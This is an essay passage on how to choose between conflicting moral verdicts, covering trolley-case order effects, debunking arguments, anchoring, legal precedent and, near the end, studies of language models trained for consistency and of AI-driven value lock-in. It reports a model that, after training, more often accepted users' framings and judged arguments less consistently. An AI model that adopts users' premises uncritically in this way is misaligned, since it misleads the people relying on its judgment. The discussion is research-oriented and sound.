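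Theoretical arguments can provide support that doesn't come from verdicts on cases. Daniels required the background theories in a wide equilibrium to rest at least partly on moral judgments other than those the principles are meant to explain. Harsanyi's argument seems to meet this condition, because it starts from ideas about impartiality and rational choice rather than from a verdict on the trolley. Anyone who accepts its premises has an independent reason to keep the verdict that turning the trolley is not wrong. Someone who rejects them can at least identify the premise she disputes and examine it without using either description of the trolley.

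The 2015 result for double effect is mildly encouraging. In the larger experiment, the order in which philosophers read the cases had no detectable effect on how many endorsed the doctrine, as we would expect if their reasons for holding it didn't depend on the cases they had just read. But their verdicts on the cases still shifted with the order. Holding a principle doesn't seem to be enough to keep a person's verdicts steady, so anyone who wants a principle to settle a conflict has to apply it deliberately.

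## Can the cause of a judgment show that it is the mistaken one?

A person who can't settle a conflict by principle can ask what caused each verdict. Suppose she condemns turning the trolley only because the word "killing" upset her, and the word is irrelevant to what she ought to do. She then has a reason to give up that verdict and keep the other.

A debunking argument tries to discredit a judgment by pointing to its cause. Yeo, in *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments*, divides such arguments into a causal premise, which identifies what produced the judgment, and a theoretical premise that a process of that kind doesn't track the moral truth. If both are true, the judgment is poor evidence.

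A person can rarely establish the causal premise by introspection because, as Nagel notes in *Intuitions and Experiments* (2011), we cannot observe how an intuition works at the moment of judgment. The evidence usually has to come from experiments.

### Quinn's rescue cases

In 1989 the philosopher Warren Quinn compared two rescues. In the first, we can save either five people drowning in one place or one person drowning somewhere else. In the second, we can reach five drowning people only by driving over and killing a man trapped on the road, who could otherwise be freed later. Most people think we may leave the one person to drown but may not drive over the trapped man. Quinn used these verdicts to support the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing the same harm.

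Horowitz (1998) argues in *Philosophical intuitions and psychological theory* that prospect theory can explain the verdicts without the doctrine. Prospect theory is Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose, and it holds that people give a loss more weight than a forgone gain of the same size. Leaving the lone swimmer only forgoes a gain, because he will die if we do nothing, whereas driving over the trapped man causes a loss, because he would otherwise live. If the difference between losses and forgone gains has no moral importance, the verdicts don't support the doctrine.

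Aversion to losses can explain this refusal only if people weigh losses much more heavily than gains. If the felt value of lives saved grows with the square root of their number, saving five people feels about 2.2 times as good as saving one. People would then refuse to drive over the man only if they weighed a loss more than 2.2 times as heavily as a gain. That is plausible, but the weight needed to explain a refusal rises with the number of people in danger. In *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014) asked people about pushing a man in front of a train to save 1,000 others. The average rating was 3.1 on a scale from 1 (certainly should not) to 6 (certainly should), so people still leaned against it. By the same calculation, they would have to weigh a loss about 32 times as heavily as a gain. Unless the felt value of lives saved barely grows when the numbers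 are large, aversion to losses can't be the whole cause.

#### Kamm's reply

Kamm (1998), in *Moral Intuitions, Cognitive Psychology, and the Harming-Versus-Not-Aiding Distinction*, replies that the distinction between losing and not gaining comes apart from the distinction between harming and not aiding. Some invented ways of leaving a woman $100 worse off than she might have been show how:

| | She loses money she had | She misses money she would have gained |
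|---|---|---|
| Harming her | Taking $100 from her purse | Tearing up a letter that contains a $100 gift for her |
| Not aiding her | Watching a thief take $100 from her purse | Not giving her $100 |

Almost everyone would think that taking the money is worse than watching a thief take it, and that tearing up the letter is worse than not giving her a present. If only losses and gains mattered to people, neither act would seem worse.

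Colombo (2018), in *Doing, Allowing, Gains, and Losses*, accepts this part of Kamm's reply. Losses and gains are outcomes, while harming and not aiding are ways of bringing outcomes about. Kamm also points out that in the disease problem, the disease causes the deaths whichever programme the official picks. The official seems to fail to prevent losses under one wording and to fail to provide gains under the other, but she harms nobody under either. So the reversal can't show that the two distinctions are the same.

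This doesn't establish which distinction produced the verdicts on Quinn's cases. To show that the distinction between doing and allowing harm is just the distinction between losses and gains, someone would need cases that hold losses and gains fixed and vary only whether a person does harm or allows it. Colombo notes that fully matched cases are hard to design.

Kamm also claims that framing doesn't affect the distinction between harming and not aiding when people apply it properly. On her account, harming someone means intruding on his body or possessions. Colombo objects that Kamm needs this definition before she can call one reading of a case correct, whereas philosophers are supposed to derive the definition from intuitions about cases. Colombo suggests that the "die" wording makes people see the official as doing harm, so they gamble to avoid it. That fits the published answers, but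 so does Kahneman and Tversky's explanation, and the "die" wording doesn't mention anyone killing anybody. Researchers could test the suggestion by asking people whether each programme does harm or allows it.

#### Van Roojen's defence of reflection

Van Roojen (1999), in *Reflective moral equilibrium and psychological theory*, argues that Horowitz misunderstands the role of higher-order reflection on intuitive verdicts. In reflective equilibrium, a person can consider what she is reacting to in a case and whether it matters, as well as collecting her reactions. If she learns that she spares the trapped man because he would live if she left him alone, she may decide that this is a good reason. But she will probably reject her reason for choosing the gamble if she learns that it was the word "die" in the question.

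Van Roojen is right that a psychological explanation isn't enough to discredit a verdict. The two versions of the disease problem describe the same facts, but Quinn's cases differ, since only the trapped man will live if we do nothing. Horowitz has to assume that this difference doesn't matter, which defenders of the doctrine deny. But the appeal to reflection is less persuasive if the same aversion to losses also affects how people reflect, since someone may then endorse her reaction only because it still feels right.

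### Testing for attachment to the status quo

Sometimes the suspected cause is specific enough to test for. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) examines status quo bias, the mistake of judging an option better because it keeps things as they are. It cites a study in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they had and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that other group, 58.3% preferred their own service and 5.8% preferred the more reliable one.

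The reversal test applies to proposals to change something that comes in degrees, such as the length of human life:

1. Someone judges that increasing it would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask her whether decreasing it would also have bad consequences overall.
3. If she says yes, ask why the present level should be better than the levels on either side.
4. If she has no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

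The test shifts the burden of proof. Usually only a few levels are better than both slightly higher and slightly lower ones, so it would be a coincidence if the present level were one of them.

Bostrom and Ord apply the test to a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics. The council worried that much longer lives might be worth less, but said it would not want to shorten lives either. It also denied that the present lifespan was ideal. Under the test, the council needed to explain why neither change would be an improvement.

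Bostrom and Ord discuss four reasons that can meet the burden, though they think none of them justifies opposing a safe way to raise everyone's intelligence:

| Reason for keeping the present level | When it works | Their reply about intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution has already found the best level | The ratio of heart size to body size | Modern life makes different demands, and evolution favours reproduction, not welfare |
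| Changing would cost too much | The United States may be right not to go metric, even if metric units are better | The costs come once and the benefits last |
| Changing is too risky | The possible gains are small and the possible losses large | The gains could be huge, and cleverer people could reduce other risks |
| Only people who will exist anyway count | A change would only create new people with better lives | People alive now could benefit too |

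Some views pass the reversal test easily. Making everyone four inches taller would mean altering clothes, vehicles and buildings for no obvious benefit, so someone can reasonably oppose it without wanting people to be shorter. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should leave more about their children to chance. He also seems to think that parents already have too much influence, so he isn't defending the status quo.

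#### The double reversal test

The double reversal test adds a story in which the status quo changes. Suppose a woman thinks that raising intelligence and lowering it would both be bad.

1. A poison that nobody can remove enters the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. A safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. She agrees that people should have the therapy.
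2. Years later, the poison is about to disappear. Because the therapy is permanent, people will become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning.
3. She has to say whether people should add more poison to keep intelligence where it is. She says no.

She originally judged that people would be better off at the present level of intelligence than at a higher one, but she now judges the reverse. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the case for the therapy is strong even without the poison. She already took account of the risks and drawbacks of becoming more intelligent when she refused to add poison, so she can't appeal to them again to defend her original verdict.

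The test gives a reason to give up her opposition to the therapy, because attachment to the present level of intelligence could explain that verdict but not her refusal to add poison. But a reluctance to interfere could explain the refusal, and so could the negative connotations of the word "poison". One can check for this reluctance by supposing that the poison will stay unless someone installs a filter. If she would install it, reluctance to interfere isn't what makes her prefer the higher level of intelligence.

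Bostrom and Ord limit both tests to judgments about consequences. The tests also require a quantity that can increase or decrease, so they don't apply to the decision whether to turn a trolley.

### Why the switch verdict moves and the footbridge verdict doesn't

Judging the footbridge case first affects people's verdicts on the switch case, but judging the switch case first does not affect their verdicts on the footbridge case. Wiegmann and Waldmann attribute this one-way order effect to the order of events in each case.

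Turning the trolley has two separate effects, saving five people and killing one. If the trolley broke down before reaching the one, the five would still live. People can therefore focus on either effect without the other. Pushing the man saves the five only by killing him, so people can think about the killing by itself, but they can't think about how the five are saved without also thinking about his death.

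According to the theory, people who read a case focus on one of its effects and carry that focus over to the next case if its structure allows. Those who read the footbridge case first focus on the killing and can keep that focus in the switch case. Those who read the switch case first focus on the saving, but they can't carry that focus over to the footbridge case because they can't separate the saving from the killing there.

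Two of the experiments tested this with three people in danger, and one of those two also tested it with 1,000. All ratings are on six-point scales.

| Question | Case | Rating when read first | Rating when read second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should someone do it to save three people? | Switch | 4.52 | 3.39 |
| | Footbridge | 2.41 | 2.70 |
| Should someone do it to save 1,000 people? | Switch | 4.94 | 3.66 |
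| | Footbridge | 3.08 | 3.37 |
| Is it killing (1) or saving (6)? | Switch | 3.95 | 3.13 |
| | Footbridge | 2.56 | 2.52 |

The ratings for killing and saving support the theory directly. Reading the footbridge case first made turning the trolley seem more like killing, while the footbridge ratings hardly changed.

The researchers used the version with 1,000 people to test a rival explanation, that order matters more when people are less sure. With so many lives at stake, the footbridge ratings moved close to the middle of the scale and the switch ratings moved away from it. The researchers inferred from this that people were less sure about the footbridge case and surer about the switch case, though they didn't ask about confidence. Order still affected only the switch case, which counts against the rival explanation.

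In another experiment, most people approved of pushing three people off the track to save them, even though the train went on to kill a man further along. This case and the footbridge case both involve pushing and produce opposite verdicts, but neither affected judgments of the other. The theory predicts this, because people can consider only the saving on its own in the new case, and only the killing on its own in the footbridge case. The one-way effect also appeared in stories about a burning house, a shark and poisonous gas, even when the two cases came from different stories.

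#### Whether the verdict that moves is the suspect one

The switch verdict changes across framings and the footbridge verdict doesn't, but this difference alone doesn't show which one to trust. The theory explains it by what people can focus on in each case, not by which verdict is right. The footbridge verdict could be stable because pushing really is wrong, or because the structure of the case keeps people from giving enough weight to the five lives.

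The switch verdict is unreliable in either order, because people focus on the saving in one and the killing in the other. A good verdict would weigh both effects together. The explanation therefore gives a reason to reconsider the case that way, but no reason to prefer the verdict from one order over the other.

Someone whose verdict on turning the trolley changes with the order of the cases also has no stable verdict on it to keep. She could apply her stable verdict on pushing the man to turning the trolley, but only if the two acts deserve the same verdict, which the experiments can't establish.

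A verdict is better evidence if it changes in response to relevant factors but not irrelevant ones. By that standard, the footbridge verdict does fairly well. Order hardly affected it, but the average rating rose from 2.41 to 3.08 when pushing would save 1,000 people instead of three. That makes the verdict look less like a reflex unaffected by the number of lives saved, though people could still be giving those lives too little weight.

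#### Confidence as a guide

*On intuitional stability* (Wright, 2010) reports two studies in which people's verdicts on particular cases were often stable and people could tell this by introspection. A person might therefore keep the verdict she feels surer of.

One difficulty is that people may not know how stable their own judgments are. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's larger experiment, philosophers who reported a stable opinion about the trolley problem showed order effects as large as those of their colleagues. Another difficulty is that some verdicts may be more stable than they seemed. Wright found an order effect in the Truetemp case, in which people judge whether a man knows the temperature when a device in his head gives him accurate beliefs about it and he doesn't know why he has them. *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) reports failed attempts to replicate this effect.

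Even if confidence did predict stability, a confident and stable verdict could still be a prejudice.

### Greene's and Singer's arguments from evolution

*What Are Moral Intuitions and Why Should We Care about Them* (Allman and Woodward, 2008) contrasts philosophers such as Kamm, who build theories to fit moral intuitions, with those such as Peter Singer, who suspect that intuition consists largely of misinformation and bias.

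Joshua Greene and his colleagues gave Singer's side some evidence in 2001. They proposed that the footbridge case triggers an emotional response, whereas the switch case mainly engages reasoning. Singer offered an evolutionary explanation in 2005. Our ancestors could hurt each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so humans evolved a strong aversion to such acts but not to pulling levers. Singer thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing existed a million years ago, so we should set aside the reaction against pushing and consider how many people will live. Greene argued in 2008 that many judgments about rights and duties have similar emotional origins, and that the philosophical theories behind them are largely rationalisations.

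The causal premise is open to doubt. Wiegmann and Waldmann cite two studies from 2013 that found no difference in emotional involvement between the switch and footbridge cases. Physical contact can't be the whole explanation either, since the runaway boxcar experiments found a similar difference in judgments when both acts required only flipping a switch.

Showing that a judgment has an irrelevant cause also isn't enough to show that it is the mistaken one. Butterfill, in *Lecture 06*, quotes Kumar and Campbell's view that experiments can show that the cause of our different responses doesn't justify them, in which case we shouldn't draw a moral distinction between the cases. We would then give the switch and footbridge cases the same verdict, but that verdict could be that both acts are wrong. To conclude that both are right, Greene and Singer need a reason to trust the process behind people's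 approval of pulling the lever. If they say that quick intuitions are unreliable in unfamiliar situations, that counts against a quick "yes" to pulling the lever as much as a quick "no" to pushing.

*Defending Moral Judgment* raises a dilemma for any attempt to discredit moral beliefs on a large scale. Framing is a bad influence but too weak to discredit most of them, while automatic emotional responses are a strong influence but aren't bad across the board. This doesn't protect a person's verdicts on turning the trolley if she has already reversed them in response to a change of wording, because the influence of framing was strong enough in her case.

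### Rini's regress

In 2016, Regina Rini objected that nobody can call a cause morally irrelevant without making a moral judgment. Her targets included Horowitz, Greene and Singer. As Yeo sets out the argument, it has four steps:

1. To show that a process doesn't track moral truth, the critic has to rely on some other moral judgments.
2. If these resemble the judgments he is attacking, he has reason to doubt them too.
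3. He should therefore check what caused them, which requires further moral judgments about which causes are reliable.
4. Those judgments need checking as well, and so on without end.

Rini compares this to testing whether a cat can recognise spiders. We seem to need to recognise spiders ourselves before we can say when the cat is wrong.

Yeo replies with a different test. Someone hides a spider in one box and a ball of dust in another, and leaves them there. The cat can see into both boxes, but we can't. If the cat pounces on each box half the time, we know that it is bad at recognising spiders, even though we don't know which box holds the spider. Similarly, if a person's verdict on an act depends only on the order of the cases, we can conclude that she isn't tracking the truth about the act, even if we don't know whether it is wrong. We need only assume that the order doesn't change whether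 the act is wrong.

Yeo also denies that the doubt has to spread. A critic of order effects can rely on judgments that experiments have found to be unaffected by order, such as the footbridge verdict. And if the doubt does spread, it may only weaken the argument. Suppose the critic becomes more confident in his theoretical premise by 0.1. Doubts about the attacked verdicts then return to the premise and reduce the gain to

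0.1 − (0.1 × D × S × B)

where D is how strongly the premise undermines those verdicts, S is how far that doubt spreads to the judgments behind the premise, and B is how much the premise depends on them. Each is between 0 and 1. If D is 0.5, S is 0.7 and B is 1, the gain falls to 0.065. It disappears only if all three are 1.

These replies give good support to the conclusion that a person's verdicts are unreliable, but they don't help her choose between them. We can show that her verdicts are unreliable without knowing which are correct, but to tell which are mistaken, we have to find out what is right or wrong in the case itself. The assumption that order doesn't matter is safe because it doesn't imply anything about whether turning the trolley is wrong. A premise that favours one verdict, such as Singer's claim that physical closeness doesn't matter or Horowitz's assumption about losses,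 is far more open to dispute, and Rini's objection has most force against premises like these.

### What would favour one verdict over the other

To identify a verdict as the mistaken one, an explanation of its cause must show that the person would have reached it even if it were false, and must leave the opposing verdict with some connection to the truth.

Suppose she starts out 50% confident that turning the trolley is wrong. Under the "killing" description, she has a 90% chance of saying "wrong" whether or not the act is wrong. Under the "saving" description, she has an 80% chance of saying "not wrong" if the act is not wrong and a 40% chance if it is. Her errors under the two descriptions are independent. The probability that she says "wrong" under the first description and "not wrong" under the second is 72% if the act is not wrong (0.9 × 0.8) and 36% if it is (0.9 × 0.4). If she gives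 those answers, she should be about 67% confident that turning the trolley is not wrong. But if her chance of saying "not wrong" under the "saving" description is also the same whether or not the act is wrong, she should stay at 50%.

Finding out whether a verdict depends on the truth is hard, and psychology alone can't do it. *Explaining Away Intuitions* gives an example from the theory of knowledge. The philosopher Ernest Sosa suggests that people who accept one proposed condition for knowledge are confusing it with a similar one. That confusion could explain their mistake if the condition is false, but Sosa has separate reasons for thinking it false, including counterexamples.

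Prejudice in hiring is a clearer case. *Debunking Moral Beliefs* describes research on implicit bias in which participants associated negative words more easily with African American faces than with white faces. Suppose an employer scores the same application 6 out of 10 under a name he associates with Black applicants and 8 under one he associates with white applicants. A negative association would explain the 6, but a positive one could also explain the 8. He can check by having colleagues score the application without a name. If they give it 8, the 6 was probably the mistake, and if they give it 7, both scores probably were. This works because a name has nothing to do with how well someone can do the job. The trolley case doesn't allow a similar check, because the verdict depends on the killing and the saving, so nobody can judge the case with both left out.

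## What happens if the wrong verdict wins and is then made stable?

Suppose a judge reaches the right verdict on a case under framing A and the wrong one under framing B, and she sees each framing half the time. In 100 cases, she makes 50 mistakes. But anyone who asks her about the same case under both framings will get different answers, so the conflict is easy to discover.

Suppose an institution makes her use one framing for every case. If it picks the right one with probability *q*, her expected error rate is 1 − *q*. She would otherwise meet each framing half the time, so imposing one reduces her errors on average whenever *q* is above one half. If the right framing already came up in 90% of cases, *q* would have to be above 90%. In the original example, with *q* at 60%, her expected mistakes fall from 50 to 40. That average combines a 60% chance of no mistakes with a 40% chance of 100.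 If the institution picks wrongly, she gives the same wrong answer every time, so asking her again no longer reveals a problem.

The harm from losing this warning sign can outweigh what the institution gained. Suppose she handles 100 cases a year. While people know about the conflict and keep looking into it, there is a 10% chance at the end of each year that someone works out which verdict is right, after which the mistakes stop.

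| Policy | Expected mistakes in 1 year | In 5 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the conflict open | 50 | 205 | 439 |
| Impose one framing for good | 40 | 200 | 800 |
| Impose one framing but keep looking | 40 | 164 | 351 |

Permanently imposing one framing is the better policy for the first five years but the worse one after that. The best policy is to impose a framing and keep investigating as hard as before, but people rarely look for mistakes in an answer that no longer varies. Suspending judgment would avoid the risk of locking in the wrong verdict, but courts and hospitals often have to decide.

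### How an early answer becomes fixed

People can impose an answer on themselves without noticing. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), the behavioural economists Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. These amounts were largely arbitrary, but each student's amounts were consistent with one another, and more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

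In later experiments, students heard an unpleasant noise and then named the payment they wanted for listening to it again. In one experiment, groups of six to eight students bid against one another for the chance to earn money this way. Before the bidding, the researchers asked some groups whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, and asked the others about $1.

| Length of noise | Average bid after the 10-cent question | Average bid after the $1 question |
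|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | $0.24 | $0.47 |
| 30 seconds | $0.38 | $1.32 |
| 60 seconds | $0.67 | $2.11 |

Each set of bids looks sensible by itself, since the bids rose with the length of the noise. Over nine rounds, the bids within each group moved closer together, but the 10-cent groups and the $1 groups did not converge with each other. Students who looked to their neighbours for confirmation would have found increasing agreement, because their neighbours had heard the same question.

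Early questions also mattered more than later ones. In another experiment, 44 students heard three different noises and considered a hypothetical payment for each. The payments rose from 10 to 50 to 90 cents for some students and fell from 90 to 50 to 10 for the others. By the third noise, everyone had considered the same three amounts. Those who had started at 90 cents had just considered 10, but they still asked for 63 cents on average, compared with 45 cents for those who had started at 10 and just considered 90.

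Ariely and colleagues infer that a person's first decision of a given kind becomes a precedent that she tries to match. If moral verdicts work similarly, someone who first sees the trolley problem in its "killing" version could then give consistent verdicts on related cases, but their consistency would be no evidence that the first verdict was right. It is uncertain, though, whether the finding extends from prices to morals. There is no correct price for hearing a noise, so the experiments show an arbitrary answer becoming fixed rather than a mistaken one. The starting number also made no detectable difference when students ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as just missing a bus.

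A price is also a matter of degree, whereas a verdict places an act on one side of a line. Three studies in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, come closer to verdicts. In some cases, people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

Reaching a verdict can also change a person's other beliefs. The psychologists Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell reviewed research on these coherence shifts in 2016. In a 1999 experiment by Holyoak and Dan Simon, people decided a libel case about a message on an internet bulletin board. They had already rated several general claims, including one about whether a bulletin board is more like a newspaper or a telephone network. By the time they reached a verdict, their ratings had shifted to support it, even for claims that had no logical connection with one another.

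This weakens the advice to test a verdict against a person's other beliefs. Suppose she condemns turning the trolley and then finds that she also thinks intentions matter more than results, that rights outweigh benefits and that the man on the side track had a special claim to safety. If she came to hold these beliefs more firmly while making up her mind, they support her verdict much less than three independent reasons would. Her views from before she read the case would be better evidence. The order in which cases are presented may also shift philosophers' general principles, though the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that it shifts their verdicts on cases.

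### Why a court might stand by a mistake

Courts in common-law countries deliberately keep their decisions stable. They usually decide a case as they decided similar ones before, even when the current judges think the earlier decision was wrong. *Precedent and Fairness* (Perry, 2023) gives an example. In 2016 the US Supreme Court struck down a Texas law restricting abortion. Four years later it struck down a nearly identical Louisiana law, although most of the justices believed the 2016 decision was a mistake.

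Perry rejects the simplest defence of this practice, that fairness always requires treating like cases alike. Executing one innocent defendant is no reason at all to execute another. He defends a weaker principle: if a court decided the first case correctly, fairness is a reason to decide the second in the same way. The court doesn't know for certain whether the first decision was correct, so it has to work with probabilities. It should follow the earlier decision if

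*p*(now) × C < *p*(then) × (C + F)

where *p*(now) is the chance that the present court is right, *p*(then) is the chance that the earlier court was right, C is the importance of deciding correctly, and F is the extra importance of deciding fairly. If the two courts are equally likely to be right, following the earlier decision is better as long as fairness matters at all. If the present court has a 60% chance of being right and the earlier one 40%, following is still better provided that fairness is more than half as important as correctness.

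Suppose someone accepted turning the trolley last year, when she read about "saving", and condemns it today after reading about "killing". She has no reason to think she judges better today, so Perry's reasoning implies that she should keep last year's verdict. But then the framing she happened to read first determines her verdict in every later case, as in the pricing experiments. And if the two verdicts are equally likely to be right, following precedent doesn't reduce the expected number of mistakes.

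Overruling can keep courts from repeating a mistake forever. Perry argues that a court should depart from precedent only when it is better placed than its predecessor, for instance because it has more evidence, more time to deliberate or more judges on the panel. When the Supreme Court considered overruling *Roe v. Wade* in 1992, it asked whether the rule had proved unworkable, whether later legal developments had made it obsolete, and whether the facts it relied on had changed. The Court kept the central ruling then but overruled it in 2022.

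All three questions concern evidence that the earlier court could not have had, and a new description of the same facts is not such evidence. Overruling therefore works well against a decision that later events discredit. It works less well against one that resulted from how the case was framed, unless someone can show that the framing led the earlier court to overlook a fact or an argument.

### A model that judged its own arguments

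De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind tested whether a language model can become more consistent without judging better (*Consistency Is Not Validity*, 2026). They trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue about moral dilemmas, hoping that rewarding it for arguing well would also make it judge well.

They took 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature. In each, a person has two duties, and a logic program confirmed that she could fulfil either one but not both. The training then went as follows:

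1. The model received a dilemma and an ethical theory to argue from, such as utilitarianism or Kantian ethics.
2. It wrote eight answers.
3. It compared every pair of answers and chose the better argument, doing so twice with the order of the two answers reversed. That made 56 comparisons for each dilemma and theory.
4. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.
5. Training made the winning kinds of argument more likely.

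The same model wrote the arguments and judged them, so training changed how it did both. Nobody told it which verdicts were right, but in the training that used plain prompts as a reference, people first chose answers they considered acceptable.

The researchers then tested the model on moral questions from other sources:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options were reordered | 14.3% | 6.6% |
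| Sided with whoever was telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the framing of the user's question | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picked the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more than twice as steady when only the order of the options changed, and its share of indirect or hedged advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. But it still sided with the narrator of a personal conflict about as often as before, even though the narrator could be either party. It also accepted more of users' assumptions. The trained model scored its own answers for this, but scoring by a larger model without this training also showed an increase, of 4.3 percentage points. The drop on fables was small but unlikely to be chance (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.8 points).

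De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict learns to reach one, and that the easiest premise to build it on is the one the user has supplied. They haven't tested this explanation, but another of their results fits it. When they showed the untrained model four well-chosen examples, the rate at which it changed its verdict after reordering fell to 2.1%, but the rate at which it accepted users' framings rose to 29%.

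The extra steadiness didn't extend to the model's other role, comparing arguments. Given 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people, it failed to choose a consistent winner in 33.5% of pairs before training and 47.3% afterwards. On the pairs where it chose a winner both times, it agreed with human raters about as often after training as before.

The evidence comes from one small model, and the researchers trained each version only once, though two variants of the training produced the same split between consistency and judgment. The reordering test used ambiguous dilemmas with no agreed answer, so nobody can say whether the verdicts that became steady were right. The study establishes that someone who checked only for reordering effects would have seen a large improvement and missed what happened to the model's judgment. It doesn't establish that consistency made the model worse.

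### Training on the majority answer

The risk is easier to measure in other training methods, which use questions with known answers. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers the same question many times, treats its most common answer as correct, and is trained to give that answer more often. Self-Harmony, the method that compares answers across paraphrases, is meant to improve on this.

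Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two ways the majority can be wrong. In the first case, the model is usually right but a small sample happens to give a wrong majority, which taking more samples fixes. In the second, the wrong answer is the model's most common one, so more samples don't help. The researchers point out that without outside information, nobody can generally tell the second case from a confident and correct majority.

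In one run, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 difficult competition problems. Its answers became almost unanimous, while its accuracy fell from only 0.8% to zero. The loss was clearer on a set of university-level maths questions, where ordinary majority training cut the same model's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%.

Most of the results were better than this. Across five small models and six tests, ordinary majority training raised accuracy in 23 of the 30 combinations, lowered it in four and broke down completely in three. On a standard set of maths problems, for example, a model with 7 billion parameters improved from 74.0% to 79.5%. This fits the opening calculation, because making an answer stable helps when it is usually right, and these models were often right before training.

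*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a wrong majority answer reinforces itself. Training rewards answers that match the majority and gives nothing to correct ones, so the wrong answer wins by a larger margin in the next round. Wrong majorities are also much more common on hard questions. If this process continues, the model stops producing the correct answer, which is the "extinction" in the title of *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026). After that, even a perfect method of choosing among the model's answers could not recover the correct one.

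The same thing could happen to a moral verdict that starts with only a small majority. Suppose a model answers that turning the trolley is wrong 60% of the time, because most of the descriptions it is given mention killing. Training on the majority answer could raise that to nearly 100%. If the verdict is mistaken, the 40% of answers that disagreed were the best available evidence of the mistake, and training would have removed nearly all of them. Researchers can find such errors in maths by checking known answers, but the trolley problem has no agreed answer to check, so they would see only that the model had become more consistent.

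### When a whole population settles on one answer

Lock-in means that a value or belief is so firmly established that later evidence of error no longer changes it. *What is lock-in*, a survey of definitions, includes a broader definition, under which any property of the world is locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. The philosopher William MacAskill warned in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that one set of values could come to dominate the world and persist almost indefinitely. That would be dangerous even if the values seemed obviously right to the people who held them. Many past societies accepted slavery, for example, and a technique for making their values permanent would have made that mistake permanent too.

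*AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence would make it possible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values without error, and to run institutions that competently pursued those values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. The argument is about whether this would be feasible, not how likely anyone is to do it.

Lock-in could also happen without anybody intending it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people who each gather evidence about some quantity and also consult the same AI system. The system learns its opinion from its users, who treat that opinion as independent evidence even though it partly consists of their own views. They therefore count the same evidence twice, become more confident, and pass the extra confidence back to the system.

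The outcome depends on the number of users, *n*, the weight λ₁ that the system gives to each user's opinion, and the weight λ₂ that each user gives to the system's. A weight of 1 means trusting someone else's opinion as much as one's own. Qiu and colleagues proved that if

*n* × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

the group has no chance of settling on the truth, however much evidence its members go on to collect. Below that threshold, they are certain to reach it eventually. With 100 users, the threshold is a weight of only 0.1 in each direction. Early evidence echoes through the group so strongly that later evidence can't outweigh it. The result assumes that people never learn to discount the system's opinion, and in practice they might check facts elsewhere or trust it less as its audience grows.

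The researchers also used a small language model to simulate 100 people. They discussed four controversial topics, such as whether a falling population is good for future generations, and consulted an "authority" that summarised the simulated people's own views. Opinions on each topic ended up bunched near one extreme.

Qiu and colleagues found more mixed evidence among real users. They analysed 837,989 conversations with ChatGPT models, measuring the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in what users wrote. Over the year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards each of the three times an updated model replaced an older one. But when they followed the most active users individually, only two of their six measures showed a statistically significant decline. They call this early evidence and say they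 aren't certain why the drops occurred. Variety could also fall without people converging on something false.

Variety matters because disagreement between people often reveals a framing conflict. Kahneman and Tversky found the framing effect in the disease problem by comparing people who had read different versions. If everyone put moral questions to a few AI systems that always described each question the same way, there might be no second group to compare.

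### Keeping a settled verdict open to correction

The easiest safeguard is to write down the losing verdict, the framing that produced it and how close the decision was. A later reader can then see that the settled verdict began as a 60–40 guess, even if thousands of consistent decisions have followed it. People should also note their views on the supporting arguments before they decide, because coherence shifts can change those views as they decide. The record is useless if nobody reads it, and anyone who dislikes the verdict can cite it whenever the verdict goes against them. Developers who train a model to be consistent need to keep its earlier answers, or the earlier model itself, since the trained model may no longer show the conflict.

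An institution can also keep the conflict visible by having reviewers judge a few cases under the other framing. The reviewers should not know the settled verdict, because people who know it will tend to match it. If the institution still acts on the settled verdict, this takes only the reviewers' time. If it acts on the reviewers' verdicts in 5 of every 100 cases, and the settled verdict has a 60% chance of being right, it should expect one extra mistake per 100 cases.

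#### Conditions for reopening

Making a verdict impossible to reopen would lock in any mistake, but letting anyone reopen it at any time would soon make decisions vary with the latest framing again. Courts address this by requiring more than disagreement with a past decision before they overrule it. A person or an institution could likewise state in advance what would count as a reason to reconsider.

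A useful condition for reopening a settled verdict is one that is more likely to occur if the verdict is wrong. Suppose the verdict has a 40% chance of being wrong. In a given year, the condition has a 30% chance of occurring if the verdict is wrong and a 10% chance if it is right. When it occurs, the chance that the verdict is wrong rises to two-thirds. Discovering that the verdict rested on a false factual belief could be such a condition. "Someone felt differently after reading another description" is a poor one, because a person whose judgment follows the framing will feel differently whether the verdict is right or wrong.

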